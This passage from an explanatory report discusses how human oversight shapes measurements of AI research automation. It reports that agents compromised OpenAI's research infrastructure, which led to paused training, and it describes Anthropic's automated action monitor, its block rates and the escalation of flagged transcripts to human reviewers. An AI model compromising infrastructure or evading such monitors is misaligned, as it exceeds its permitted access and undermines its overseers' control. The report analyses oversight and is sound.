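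OpenAI's pauses in 2026 belong to the second kind. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Because people paused the work, a chart of those models' progress would show a plateau during those weeks that had nothing to do with the agents' ability.

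A second restriction shows how easily research can continue on other models. On August 7, OpenAI limited work on its model Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models were already using almost three times as much computing as Astra-class models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

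Anthropic's monitoring is also mainly for safety. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of the most serious to people. Machines do nearly all of this checking, and the low rate of blocked actions doesn't measure the quality of the agents' research.

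Safety rules can also affect measures of automation. AL5 requires a system to deploy its own solution, so if a company insisted that a person approve every deployment, none of its work could reach AL5, however capable its models became. The absence of AL5 work at Anthropic may therefore partly reflect the company's rules. The rules can't be the only reason, since OpenAI's intervention figures and the two rejected papers point to limits on what agents of this period could do alone.

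A company could separate the two kinds of oversight by recording what each human review changed. If reviewers approved 98 of 100 changes without corrections and found only minor faults in the other two, removing the review would probably slow progress very little, though it might still be reckless. If they had to correct 40, the loop would depend on them. For research directions, the company could let agents work in a secure environment on some projects that people had rejected, and see how many succeeded.
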